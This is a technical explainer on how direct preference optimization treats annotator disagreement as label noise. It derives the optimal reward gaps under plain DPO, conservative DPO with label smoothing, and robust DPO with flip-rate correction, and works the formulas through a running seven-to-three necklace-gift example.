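# Treating annotator disagreement as label noise in direct preference optimization

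## Preference votes, the DPO loss and the reward gap

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a separate reward model to the judgements, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on it. DPO omits both steps and trains the language model directly on the judgements with an ordinary classification loss.

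Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, A and B, and at least one annotator's choice between them. The standard loss takes one winner and one loser from each pair, but annotators do not always agree on the winner. A common approach is to treat disagreement as label noise, which assumes that one response really is better and that votes for the other are mistakes.

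*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) discusses a prompt in which a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response has 53 words and the other has 356. Suppose that ten annotators compare the two, and that seven prefer the short response (A) and three prefer the long one (B). The vote share q, the fraction of annotators who prefer A, is 0.7 in this sample. If q is also well away from 0 and 1 in the whole population of possible annotators, the pair is a contested pair, even if the dataset doesn't record the three dissenting votes.

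### How a dataset records the split

Some datasets keep every vote. The closest match to the example is Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe. It has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, though each annotator picks one response out of four. MultiPref is a smaller-panel case: two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons on a five-point scale, according to Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*

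A developer who has all the votes can compute q and use it as a soft label, a target between 0 and 1 that replaces the single winner. The developer must also decide how to count ties. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each side and discards pairs where q is exactly one half, which are the most evenly contested. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) leaves ties out of the count for one of its datasets. If six annotators chose A, two chose B and two called a tie, half-votes would give q = 0.7 and leaving out the ties would give 0.75.

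More often the dataset keeps only the majority winner, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe as standard practice in training reward models. The dataset then records the necklace pair as "A beat B", just as it would after a vote of ten to zero.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate aggregation rule. Its dataset, from NVIDIA, has over 40,000 samples, with three to five scores collected per pair on a scale from −3 (A much better) to 3 (B much better). The rule keeps the three scores that agree most, drops the pair if those three span more than 2 points, and otherwise averages and rounds them. If the scores are −2, −2, −2, 1 and 2, annotators split three to two in favor of A, but the rule keeps only the three scores of −2 and labels the pair a clear win for A.

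An earlier NVIDIA dataset used the same rule. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) gives the example of scores −3, −1, 2 and 3, where even the three closest span 4 points, so the filter removes the pair. The filter raised the dataset's Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, from 0.489 to 0.843. Such a rise is unsurprising because the filter removes the disagreements that κ measures.

A small panel may have no majority. In MultiPref the two experts on an item disagree 50.1% of the time, so a tie-breaking convention decides the "expert majority" on about half the corpus. Jha compared the expert label with the crowd label under several conventions. The two labels had opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of items, depending only on the convention.

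The third kind of record is a single annotator's choice. The Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, on which Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO, has one preference label for each of its roughly 170,000 dialogues. PRISM, a later dataset built to capture diverse views, also has one annotator per prompt. If the necklace pair had gone to one annotator drawn at random from the ten, the record would show A as the winner with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, but it would not show that the pair was contested.

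### Three readings of seven against three

Suppose the ten votes have survived. They are open to at least three readings.

One explanation for a seven-to-three vote for response A over response B is that A is better and three annotators misread the prompt, clicked the wrong button or missed a flaw in B. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) formalises this with a random-flip model, in which each true preference is reversed in the dataset with some probability ε below one half, called the flip rate. If every careful reader would choose A, a flip rate of 0.3 gives seven votes to three on average.

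Another possibility is that the responses are close in quality. All ten annotators care about the same things, but A is only slightly better by that common standard, so small differences in attention or mood decide each vote. The same annotator might answer differently if asked twice, and there is no mistake to correct.

Annotators may instead disagree because their tastes differ. For example, seven might want a short answer and three a thorough one, and each would vote the same way every time. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines preference probability in a way that fits this reading. The probability that A beats B is an average over human raters, and the randomness comes entirely from which rater is asked.

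### Rewards, the reference policy and the KL penalty

To turn votes into a training signal, DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response to a prompt a numerical reward r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and reward differences of 0.85, 2.2 and 4.6 give 0.70, 0.90 and 0.99. A probability of 1 would require an infinite difference. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing. The same reward function also applies to everybody, so a vote of seven to three becomes a reward difference of 0.85 whether it came from errors, a close call or two groups with opposite tastes.

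Training a model to maximise reward alone is risky, because the reward estimate is reliable only for responses similar to those that annotators saw. RLHF therefore starts from a reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the model that is usually the product of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and penalises the trained policy π for departing from it. ("Policy" here means the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses.) The objective is to maximise

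E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from the trained policy, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The coefficient β sets how strong the penalty is, so a large β keeps the trained policy near the reference, while a small β lets it move further from it to increase the reward.

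This problem has an exact solution, and DPO comes from reading that solution backwards. For any reward function, the best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, since the number of possible responses is astronomical. But Z is the same for A and B, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels. What remains is

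r(A) − r(B) = β · h, with h = log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B)).

The log-ratio gap, h, is the increase in A's log-probability over the reference policy minus the increase in B's. DPO multiplies h by β to get the reward gap, m = βh, which it treats as the difference in reward between the two responses. Both gaps are zero when training starts, because the policy is still identical to the reference.

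Substituting m for the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model gives σ(m) as the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A. The DPO loss for a label that names A as the winner is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(m).

A label with B as the winner contributes −log σ(−m) instead. At the start of training, m = 0 and either label contributes log 2, or 0.69. If training has raised the gap to 3, the loss is 0.05 for an A label and 3.05 for a B label.

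### Where the loss settles on a split pair

Now feed all ten votes on the necklace pair into this loss. The average loss per vote, for a pair with vote share q, is

L(m) = −q · log σ(m) − (1 − q) · log σ(−m).

Its derivative with respect to m is

−q · (1 − σ(m)) + (1 − q) · σ(m) = σ(m) − q.

The derivative is negative while the predicted probability σ(m) is below the vote share and positive once it is above. The loss therefore has a single minimum, where σ(m) = q. Solving for m gives DPO's optimum for the pair:

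m* = log(q / (1 − q)).

At q = 0.7 this is log(7/3), or 0.85.

Each A label pushes the gap m up with strength 1 − σ(m), and each B label pushes it down with strength σ(m). At m = 0.85, the seven A labels push with strength 0.3 each and the three B labels with strength 0.7 each. Both sides total 2.1, so the gap stops moving. Rafailov and colleagues regard this weighting as essential. It makes a label push hard when the model ranks the pair wrongly and gently when it ranks the pair correctly. In their experiments, a version without the weights could make the language model degenerate.

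Without the three B labels, the loss is −log σ(m) alone, which falls as m rises and never reaches a minimum. The upward push on m shrinks to 0.01 at m = 4.6 but never reaches zero. The way a dataset records the split therefore determines the target of DPO training.

| What the dataset holds for the 7–3 pair | Vote share in the loss | Optimal reward gap m* |
|---|---|---|
| All ten votes | 0.7 | 0.85 |
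| The majority winner | 1 | +∞ |
| One annotator's choice, A (probability 0.7) | 1 | +∞ |
| One annotator's choice, B (probability 0.3) | 0 | −∞ |

Overconfident optimization occurs when training pushes a pair's reward gap beyond what the population vote share supports. If the population prefers A to B by seven to three, that limit is 0.85. Training on either the majority label or a single A label pushes the gap above the limit, while training on a single B label produces a large gap in the wrong direction.

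With a reward gap of 0.85, h = 0.85/β, so the trained model's odds of producing A rather than B depend on β. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the optimal policy favours A by 7 to 3 when β = 1, by about 1.2 to 1 when β = 5, and by about 4,800 to 1 when β = 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues tried all three values in their sentiment experiment. With a small β, a model can therefore fit the votes perfectly and still almost never produce the minority's choice. This results from maximising reward under a weak penalty and is distinct from overconfident optimization as defined here.

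### Why an infinite target defeats the KL penalty

Azar and colleagues show that β, which is meant to keep the model near its reference policy, cannot do so when all the votes on a pair of responses favor the same one.

They argue that if annotators always prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry model can match that probability of 1 only with an infinite reward difference. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of A over B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β), where β is the strength of the penalty (they write it as τ, both in DPO and in their own method). Dividing an infinite difference by any finite β leaves it infinite, so the optimal policy gives B a probability of zero, however strong the penalty. When the reward difference is finite, the penalty does restrain the policy, but its effect weakens as preferences approach certainty.

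The infinite case matters even if real populations are almost never unanimous, because the loss is computed from a sample of votes. Azar and colleagues take a true preference of 0.8 for A over B as their example. The right target for the reward gap is then log 4, or 1.39. With only a few data points, however, the observed preference can easily be 1, and the optimal policy for that sample gives B zero probability however strong the penalty is. Three independent annotators will all choose A with probability 0.8³, or 51%, and five will do so with probability 33%. With only one annotator, the observed preference is always 0 or 1.

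The same paper includes a small simulation with three possible responses. The dataset compares each pair once, and the results form a consistent ranking. In runs of 18,000 training steps, repeated with ten random seeds, DPO converged on the top-ranked response alone at every penalty strength tested, so three labels were enough to override the reference policy. The simulation establishes the mechanism, but its model had only three parameters and the labels covered every comparison, so the extent of the effect in a language model remains open.

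Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for every response. Every global optimum of the DPO loss then has an infinite log-ratio gap on every pair, for any positive β. In their account, β can only limit how fast training approaches an infinite gap.

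A real network shares its parameters across all responses, so giving each response its own parameter is an idealisation. Fisch and colleagues argue that it is closer to practice than it seems, because preference data typically has only one or a few annotations per pair, while models have billions of parameters, far more than there are pairs. Their argument is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it does not establish how large the gaps become before a developer stops training. Stopping early is itself a form of regularisation, as Azar and colleagues point out.

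The target is infinite at certainty because it is the logarithm of the odds, which also makes a small change in preference probability near certainty count as much as a large change near one half. Moving the probability from one half to two thirds, or from an even split to a two-to-one majority, raises the target gap by 0.69. Moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the gap by 0.70, although a handful of votes cannot distinguish those two probabilities.

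RLHF uses the same Bradley–Terry model and KL penalty as DPO, and Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods share an optimal policy as long as the Bradley–Terry loss has a finite minimiser. In theory, one-sided labels should harm RLHF just as badly. They argue that RLHF is less affected in practice because the reward model never fits its data exactly. Fitting one-sided labels exactly would require infinite rewards, but developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite, so the KL penalty can still counterbalance them. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection.

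Azar and colleagues offer this as an interpretation of existing practice and do not test it. Fisch and colleagues come to a similar view and bring back an explicit reward model, which they train first and then use to fit DPO's reward gap to finite reward differences. This method did better than DPO when they made summary length a misleading cue in the training data. That support is indirect, because the test concerns a systematic bias in the labels rather than a split among annotators. Finite rewards may still be inaccurate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response on contested pairs about as strongly as on pairs where annotators agreed.

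Three variants of the DPO loss are meant to keep the reward gap from growing without bound, each with a different assumption about the labels. Conservative DPO (cDPO) assumes that every label has the same fixed chance ε of being wrong, and softens the labels accordingly. Robust DPO (rDPO) assumes that random flips at a known rate ε have corrupted clean Bradley–Terry preferences, so that a corrected loss can recover the clean preferences on average. Identity preference optimization (IPO) drops the Bradley–Terry model and assumes that training should maximise the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1.

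## Label smoothing in conservative DPO

Conservative DPO changes one number in the DPO loss, the probability that the model should assign to the recorded winner. Ordinary DPO uses a target of 1. Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the DPO paper, proposed a lower target in a 2023 note, *A note on DPO with noisy preferences and relationship to IPO*. According to Chowdhury and colleagues and *Marco-o1 v2* (2025), he argued that if each label has a small probability ε of being wrong, a label that names A as the winner is right with probability 1 − ε, so the model should assign 1 − ε to A and ε to B.

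For a label that names A, the loss becomes

loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m).

The first term is the DPO loss for the recorded label, and the second is the DPO loss for the opposite label. With ε = 0, this is ordinary DPO. With ε = 0.5, the loss is the same whichever response the annotator preferred, so the labels have no effect on training.

The developer chooses ε. In 2024, the documentation for Hugging Face's open-source *DPO Trainer* described cDPO as an option with ε between 0 and 0.5. The default was 0, which left smoothing off. By August 2026, Hugging Face documented the same setting only for robust DPO and a loss called EXO, and no longer mentioned cDPO by name.

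### Earlier uses of label smoothing

Label smoothing is older than DPO. A classifier trained on hard labels has a target probability of 1, which it can never reach, and DPO has the same target when the votes are one-sided. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability to the other classes. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) traces its use in deep learning to 2016 work by Szegedy and colleagues. Müller and colleagues studied its effects in 2019, and Chowdhury and colleagues cite that study as a motivation for cDPO, because smoothing can reduce overfitting to noisy data.

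Label smoothing has also been used to train reward models for RLHF. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, Binghai Wang and colleagues did this in 2024 with exactly the cDPO loss, and got better results on noisy preferences than with ordinary RLHF. A smoothed reward model has a finite target even when all the annotators agree. Azar and colleagues thought this kind of regularisation was protecting RLHF, and cDPO builds it into the DPO loss.

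### What one label does during training

Take a single label that names A, with ε = 0.1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the reward gap m is σ(m) − (1 − ε), so training pushes the gap upward with strength

σ(−m) − ε.

DPO's push is σ(−m). Smoothing subtracts the same amount, ε, from it at every value of m.

| Reward gap m | Upward push, DPO | Upward push, cDPO (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
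| −3 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 2.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | −0.09 |

Training starts at m = 0 with a push of 0.40. The gap grows, the model's predicted probability σ(m) rises, and the push weakens. When σ(m) reaches 0.9 the push is zero. If a large training step carries the gap past that point, the gradient changes sign and pulls it back. The gap therefore has a finite resting place, where σ(m) = 1 − ε, or

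m* = log((1 − ε)/ε).

At ε = 0.1 this cap is log 9, or 2.20.

The cap is where one label would leave the gap if nothing else acted on it. The loss pulls a gap above this cap back down, but only weakly. The pull stays below ε and approaches it as the gap grows, so at ε = 0.1 even a very large gap meets a downward pull of less than 0.1. In a real network, all pairs share parameters, so the other pairs can hold a gap above its cap.

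### How much the cap permits

A finite target gives the KL penalty something to work against. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, treat cDPO as classification with the soft labels 1 − ε and ε, and conclude that it avoids the vanishing penalty that Azar and colleagues found in DPO. In their formula for the optimum, training multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing the winner rather than the loser by

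((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β).

With ε = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 9 when β = 1, 81 when β = 0.5, and 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, when β = 0.1. Hugging Face's 2024 documentation gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for β, and the trainer's default is 0.1. So β controls how far the policy moves, but the default setting allows a huge movement.

A response's probability is a product over all its words, so small changes to each word can shift the odds between two whole responses by a factor of 3.5 billion. For the necklace responses, with 53 and 356 words, training could reach that factor by making each word of A about 5% more likely and each word of B about 5% less likely. But a model that started out equally likely to give either response would then almost never give B. Smoothing at this strength prevents the gap from growing forever, but it does little to keep the minority's choice in the model's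 output.

The cap also applies only to the gap and does not fix the two probabilities separately. Asadi and colleagues illustrate this with ε = 1/11, β = 1 and reference probabilities of 0.02 for the winner and 0.01 for the loser. At the optimum, the winner must be 20 times as likely as the loser. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, but so do 0.004 and 0.0002. In the second case, training has made both responses less likely and moved the lost probability to responses that no annotator saw. Ordinary DPO has the same weakness. No choice of ε would remove it, so Asadi and colleagues add a constraint on the two probabilities.

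### When the label is wrong

cDPO is meant for cases where the recorded preference is a mistake. For example, every careful reader would choose A, but the only annotator clicked the wrong button, so the dataset records B as the winner.

Under DPO, the label pushes the gap down with strength σ(m) and never stops. cDPO reduces that strength to σ(m) − ε, so the push stops where σ(m) = ε, which is at m = −2.20 for ε = 0.1. The label still moves the gap in the wrong direction, and if it alone determines the gap, the model learns to predict B with 90% confidence. At β = 0.1, the model's odds of giving B rather than A have then risen by a factor of 3.5 billion.

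Smoothing also helps least when the model is right and the label is wrong. If training on other pairs has already taught the model to prefer A with a gap of 3, the mistaken label pushes that gap down with strength 0.95 under DPO and 0.85 under cDPO, a reduction of only about a tenth. A wrong label is indistinguishable from a correct one that the model has yet to learn, so DPO's weighting gives both a strong push.

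Smoothing prevents only the last stage of memorisation. Once the model has learned to prefer the wrong response, DPO keeps widening the gap between the two responses, but cDPO doesn't. Whether the model learns the wrong preference at all depends on the other labels that bear on the pair.

### The optimum for a split vote

Now suppose that several annotators have judged the same pair, and that a share q of the labels name A. An A label has a target of 1 − ε for A's probability, and a B label has a target of ε. The average target is

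q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

The derivative of the average loss is σ(m) minus this number, so the optimum satisfies

σ(m*) = ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

Huang and colleagues prove a more general version in which ε may depend on the model's own prediction, and show that the minimum is unique. Subtracting one half from both sides makes the effect easier to see:

σ(m*) − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(q − ½).

Smoothing multiplies the distance from an even split by 1 − 2ε. This factor is positive because ε is below one half, so the response with more votes is still preferred. With ε = 0.1, the distance shrinks by a fifth, but the reward gap shrinks by a proportion that depends on how lopsided the vote was.

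| Vote share q | DPO's gap | cDPO's predicted probability (ε = 0.1) | cDPO's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.892 | 2.11 |
| 1 | +∞ | 0.90 | 2.20 |

The necklace pair loses about a fifth of its gap, a pair with a 99-to-1 vote loses more than half, and a unanimous pair's gap goes from infinite to finite. Smoothing therefore mostly affects near-unanimous pairs. It does not identify which side of the vote was wrong. If mistakes have given the worse response a majority, cDPO also favours that response, though with less confidence.

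These figures assume that the loss uses all the votes. If the dataset keeps only the majority winner of the seven-to-three vote, q in the loss is 1 and the gap settles at 2.20. That is far better than a gap that grows without bound, but still well above 0.85, the limit for a population that splits seven to three. Setting ε = 0.3 would bring the gap down to 0.85, but it would do so for every pair in the dataset, including those on which all annotators agree.

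### Why the best amount of smoothing varies by pair

Huang and colleagues argue for smoothing even when no annotator has made a mistake. When a dataset has one label per pair, that label is a random draw from the population's preferences, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient that the whole population's preferences would give. Smoothing reduces the noise but adds some bias.

The size of each effect follows from the loss. An A label gives a derivative of σ(m) − (1 − ε) and a B label gives σ(m) − ε. The two differ by 1 − 2ε, so the variance of the estimate is q(1 − q)(1 − 2ε)², where q is now the population vote share. Without smoothing, the estimate is right on average but has the most variance. At ε = 0.5 both labels give the same derivative, so the variance is zero and the label has no influence. In between, the average is off by ε(2q − 1). Adding the square of that bias to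 the variance and minimising the total over ε gives

ε = 2q(1 − q),

which is the formula that Huang and colleagues derive for squared error. It recommends smoothing of 0.42 for a pair that splits seven to three and 0.02 for one that splits 99 to 1. On this argument a developer should smooth contested pairs heavily and clear ones hardly at all, whereas cDPO applies one ε to everything.

The developer rarely knows q, so Huang and colleagues estimate it indirectly. During training, their method groups pairs by the model's confidence and sets each group's ε to the fraction of its labels that contradict the model. In the ideal case, ε is the minority's share of the vote, or 0.3 for the necklace pair. They tested this ideal ε in simulated logistic regressions, some with only two or two and a half times as many examples as parameters. Average test loss was lower than without smoothing, which supports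 the case for reducing variance when data is scarce. But the simulation supplied the true probabilities, which no preference dataset contains.

Heavy smoothing also shifts the optimum. With ε = 0.3, the optimum for a seven-to-three pair is a predicted probability of 0.58 and a gap of 0.32, less than half the gap the votes support. The reduction in variance is worth that bias when each pair has one label. With enough votes per pair, the average is already reliable, so smoothing only adds bias. A developer who has the votes can use them directly. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes cDPO in this broader form, with a separate soft label for each pair instead of a fixed ε.

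### Counting the same errors twice

Using 1 − ε as the target means assuming that every true preference is certain and that votes split only because of recording errors. Under these assumptions, a single label for A is correct with probability 1 − ε if nothing else favours either response.

Even this account no longer supports smoothing when the same pair has more labels. At an error rate of 0.1, ten annotators who all prefer A will produce nine votes for A and one for B on average. Trained on all ten votes, plain DPO settles at a predicted probability of 0.9 for A, which already reflects the errors. cDPO settles at 0.82 on the same votes, because smoothing applies the error rate a second time to votes that already contain errors (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

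The same thing happens when true preferences are divided. Suppose that 70% of careful readers would choose A, but errors reverse a tenth of the votes, so the recorded share for A falls to 0.66. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that DPO's optimum follows the recorded share, errors included. The reward gap is therefore 0.66, compared with 0.85 for error-free votes. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the predicted probability further, to 0.63, and the reward gap to 0.52. Even though ε matches the error rate exactly, smoothing leaves the model further from the true preferences than ignoring the errors would.

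This can also apply to a dataset with one label per pair. A network can pool the labels of many similar pairs. Errors then appear as disagreement within the group, and DPO partly accounts for them without smoothing. The case for cDPO is strongest when the network memorises each pair separately, because the cap then stops the gap from growing.

*ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put noise in preference data at 20% to 40%. If ε were set to these rates, the cap would be between 1.39 and 0.41. But *ROPO* counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones, so a developer who sets ε from such a figure treats close calls as recording errors. If the three dissenters on the necklace pair wanted a thorough answer, none of their votes is an error and the correct flip rate is zero. Smoothing may still help limit overfitting, but ε would no longer measure anything about the annotators.

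Chowdhury and colleagues object that cDPO's loss is biased, because its average over random label flips does not equal the DPO loss on the clean labels. Labeling errors pull the recorded vote share toward one half. A loss that recovers the clean preferences has to reverse this, but smoothing pulls the share even closer to one half.

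## Correcting for a flip rate in robust DPO

Like cDPO, robust DPO (rDPO) assumes that a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, but it moves the reward gap in the opposite direction. Chowdhury and colleagues designed it so that a developer who knows ε gets, on average, the model that training on error-free labels would have produced.

### The random-flip model

An annotator first forms a true preference, which follows the Bradley–Terry model and favours A with some probability p. Chance then reverses the recorded preference with probability ε. An A in the dataset is therefore either a true A that survived or a true B that flipped, and the expected share of recorded votes for A is

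q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Robust DPO uses the same flip rate ε for every pair, however long or confusing the responses are, and the theory assumes that the developer knows ε. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. Whether ε can be inferred from preference data at all is a separate problem.

The model allows people's true preferences to differ, but the choice of ε determines how much of a split counts as error. The necklace pair received seven votes for A and three for B. At ε = 0.1, the model implies that 75% of true preferences favour A and that a quarter of the votes for B are mistakes. At ε = 0.2, those shares rise to 83% and more than half. At ε = 0.3, the model implies that everybody truly prefers A and that all three votes for B are mistakes.

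Since p cannot exceed 1, q cannot exceed 1 − ε. With a flip rate of 0.1, a very large panel should never give either response more than 90% of its votes. A small panel can exceed 90% by chance, and a single annotator always gives one response 100% of the vote.

### A loss that is correct on average

The method is older than DPO. Nagarajan Natarajan, who also co-wrote the rDPO paper, showed with Dhillon and other colleagues in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013) how to correct the loss of any two-class classifier for random label flips. Their method allows each class its own flip rate, while rDPO uses one rate for both.

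Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss on a label that names A, so that a label naming B has loss ℓ(−m). The aim is to find two corrected losses, u for a recorded A and v for a recorded B, whose average over random flips equals the loss on the true label. If the true preference is A, the dataset records A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, which requires

(1 − ε)u + εv = ℓ(m).

If the true preference is B, the same reasoning gives

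εu + (1 − ε)v = ℓ(−m).

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, eliminates v. The factor left in front of u is (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε, so

u = [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

This is the rDPO loss for a label that names A. The loss for B is the same with m and −m exchanged. Chowdhury and colleagues prove the result in the other direction, by substituting the formula and averaging over the flip:

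[(1 − ε)²ℓ(m) − ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−m) + ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−m) − ε²ℓ(m)] / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(m).

The middle terms cancel, and the remaining terms reduce to the clean DPO loss. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the argument doesn't depend on the form of ℓ, so the same correction works for IPO's squared loss and for training the reward model in RLHF.

With a flip rate of ε = 0.1 and a reward gap of 3 in favor of A, the corrected loss is −0.33 when the recorded label is A and 3.42 when it is B. If A is the true preference, A is recorded nine times as often as B, so the average loss is 0.05, the same as DPO's loss on a clean A label. Unlike DPO's loss, the corrected loss can be negative.

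The logistic function has a property that explains the negative value: ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m. Substituting this into the losses for a label that names A gives

rDPO: ℓ(m) − m · ε/(1 − 2ε)

cDPO: ℓ(m) + m · ε

Both variants add a linear term to the DPO loss. In cDPO, the term is a penalty proportional to m, the reward gap in the label's favour, and in rDPO it is a bonus proportional to m. A linear term has no curvature, so the rDPO loss is convex in m, like the DPO loss. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the correction preserves convexity for any loss with the same curvature under both labels, including the logistic loss. Convexity rules out local minima that aren't global, but it doesn't prevent a loss from decreasing without limit, and the rDPO loss, unlike the DPO loss, has no lower bound. Natarajan and colleagues state their averaging result for bounded losses, and the DPO loss has no upper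 bound, but the algebra still holds at every finite gap.

### The optimum for a split vote

Suppose that a share q of a pair's recorded votes name A. The bonus favours a larger gap on A labels and a smaller one on B labels, so the derivative of the average rDPO loss is

σ(m) − q − (2q − 1) · ε/(1 − 2ε).

Setting this to zero gives

σ(m*) = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε),

or, measured from an even split,

σ(m*) − ½ = (q − ½) / (1 − 2ε).

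cDPO multiplies the distance from an even split by 1 − 2ε, and rDPO divides by it.

| Recorded vote share q | DPO's gap | rDPO's predicted probability (ε = 0.1) | rDPO's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.875 | 1.95 |
| 0.89 | 2.09 | 0.9875 | 4.37 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1 | +∞ |
| 1 | +∞ | none (the formula gives 1.125) | no optimum |

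If the true preference is 0.70 and a tenth of the votes are flipped, the observed preference is q = 0.66. The correction recovers the true preference of 0.70, with a gap of 0.85. DPO would have settled at a gap of 0.66, and cDPO at a gap of 0.52.

At q = 0.9 the average loss reduces to ℓ(m), the loss for a clean and unanimous vote, which falls towards zero as the gap grows. This is consistent with the model, since if a tenth of the labels flip and a tenth dissent, all the dissent is error. Above 0.9 the formula requires a probability greater than 1. The average loss is then close to a straight line with slope −(q − 0.9)/0.8 for large gaps, so it has no lower bound. The same happens when q is below 0.1 and the gap grows in the other direction.

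A pair has a finite optimum only if the minority's share of the recorded vote exceeds ε. The necklace pair has a finite optimum at ε = 0.2 (a gap of 1.61), an infinite one at ε = 0.3, and none at ε = 0.4. Sampling can leave a pair without a finite optimum even when ε is exactly right. If the true preference is 0.70 and ε is 0.1, about 10% of ten-annotator panels will give A nine or more votes, and the pair will then have no finite optimum, although its true gap is only 0.85.

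Mistakes in ε also matter more as ε rises. For a recorded share of 0.66, the gap is 0.85 at an assumed rate of 0.1, 1.19 at 0.2, 2.20 at 0.3 and infinite at 0.34. Natarajan and colleagues report that their methods are fairly robust to misspecified noise rates, after shifting the assumed rates by up to 0.4 on six small classification datasets. However, they measured accuracy, which depends only on which class the classifier favours. When both classes have the same flip rate, changing the assumed rate changes how large the gap should be but not which response has the higher target. Their result is therefore only weak evidence that a misspecified rate won't cause overconfidence.

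If the necklace votes differ only because of taste, the population supports a gap of 0.85, but rDPO with ε = 0.1 has a target of 1.10. This is overconfident optimization, even though the loss includes every vote. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the optimal policy's odds of producing A rather than B are about 59,000 to 1 under rDPO, compared with 4,800 to 1 under DPO.

### What one label does during training

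A single label that names A pushes the gap up with strength

σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε).

The first part is DPO's push, which fades as the model learns the label. The second part is constant, 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and 2 at ε = 0.4, so the total push never falls below that value, however large the gap becomes. Under rDPO, the gap for a pair that the network fits separately therefore keeps growing at a steady rate for as long as training lasts. DPO's target gap is also infinite, but its fading push slows the growth.

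The constant also weakens the weighting that Rafailov and colleagues regarded as essential to DPO. DPO's weight on each label ranges from 0 to 1, but at ε = 0.4 rDPO's ranges only from 2 to 3, so a label the model has already learned still counts about two-thirds as much as one it strongly contradicts. This did no obvious harm in Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review experiment, which used that flip rate but ran for only 1,000 steps.

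Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that when a preference has flipped, rDPO's updates are also "more aggressive in the wrong direction" than those of DPO or cDPO. They argue that the larger updates still do more good than harm on average because fewer than half of the labels flip.

Suppose everybody prefers A, the model's gap is already 3, and a tenth of the labels are flipped. Under robust DPO, each correct label pushes the gap up with strength 0.17, and each flipped label pushes it down with strength 1.08. Weighted nine to one, the net push is upward at 0.05, the same as DPO would apply with clean labels. Plain DPO on the noisy labels would have a net downward push of 0.05, because its optimal gap is only 2.20 when 90% of the recorded labels favor A. The correction works here, but the net push is a small difference between large opposing pushes, so reaching the same parameters as with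 clean labels requires the right mix of correct and flipped labels. If a pair has only one label and that label is flipped, the pair has no correct labels to offset the stronger downward push.

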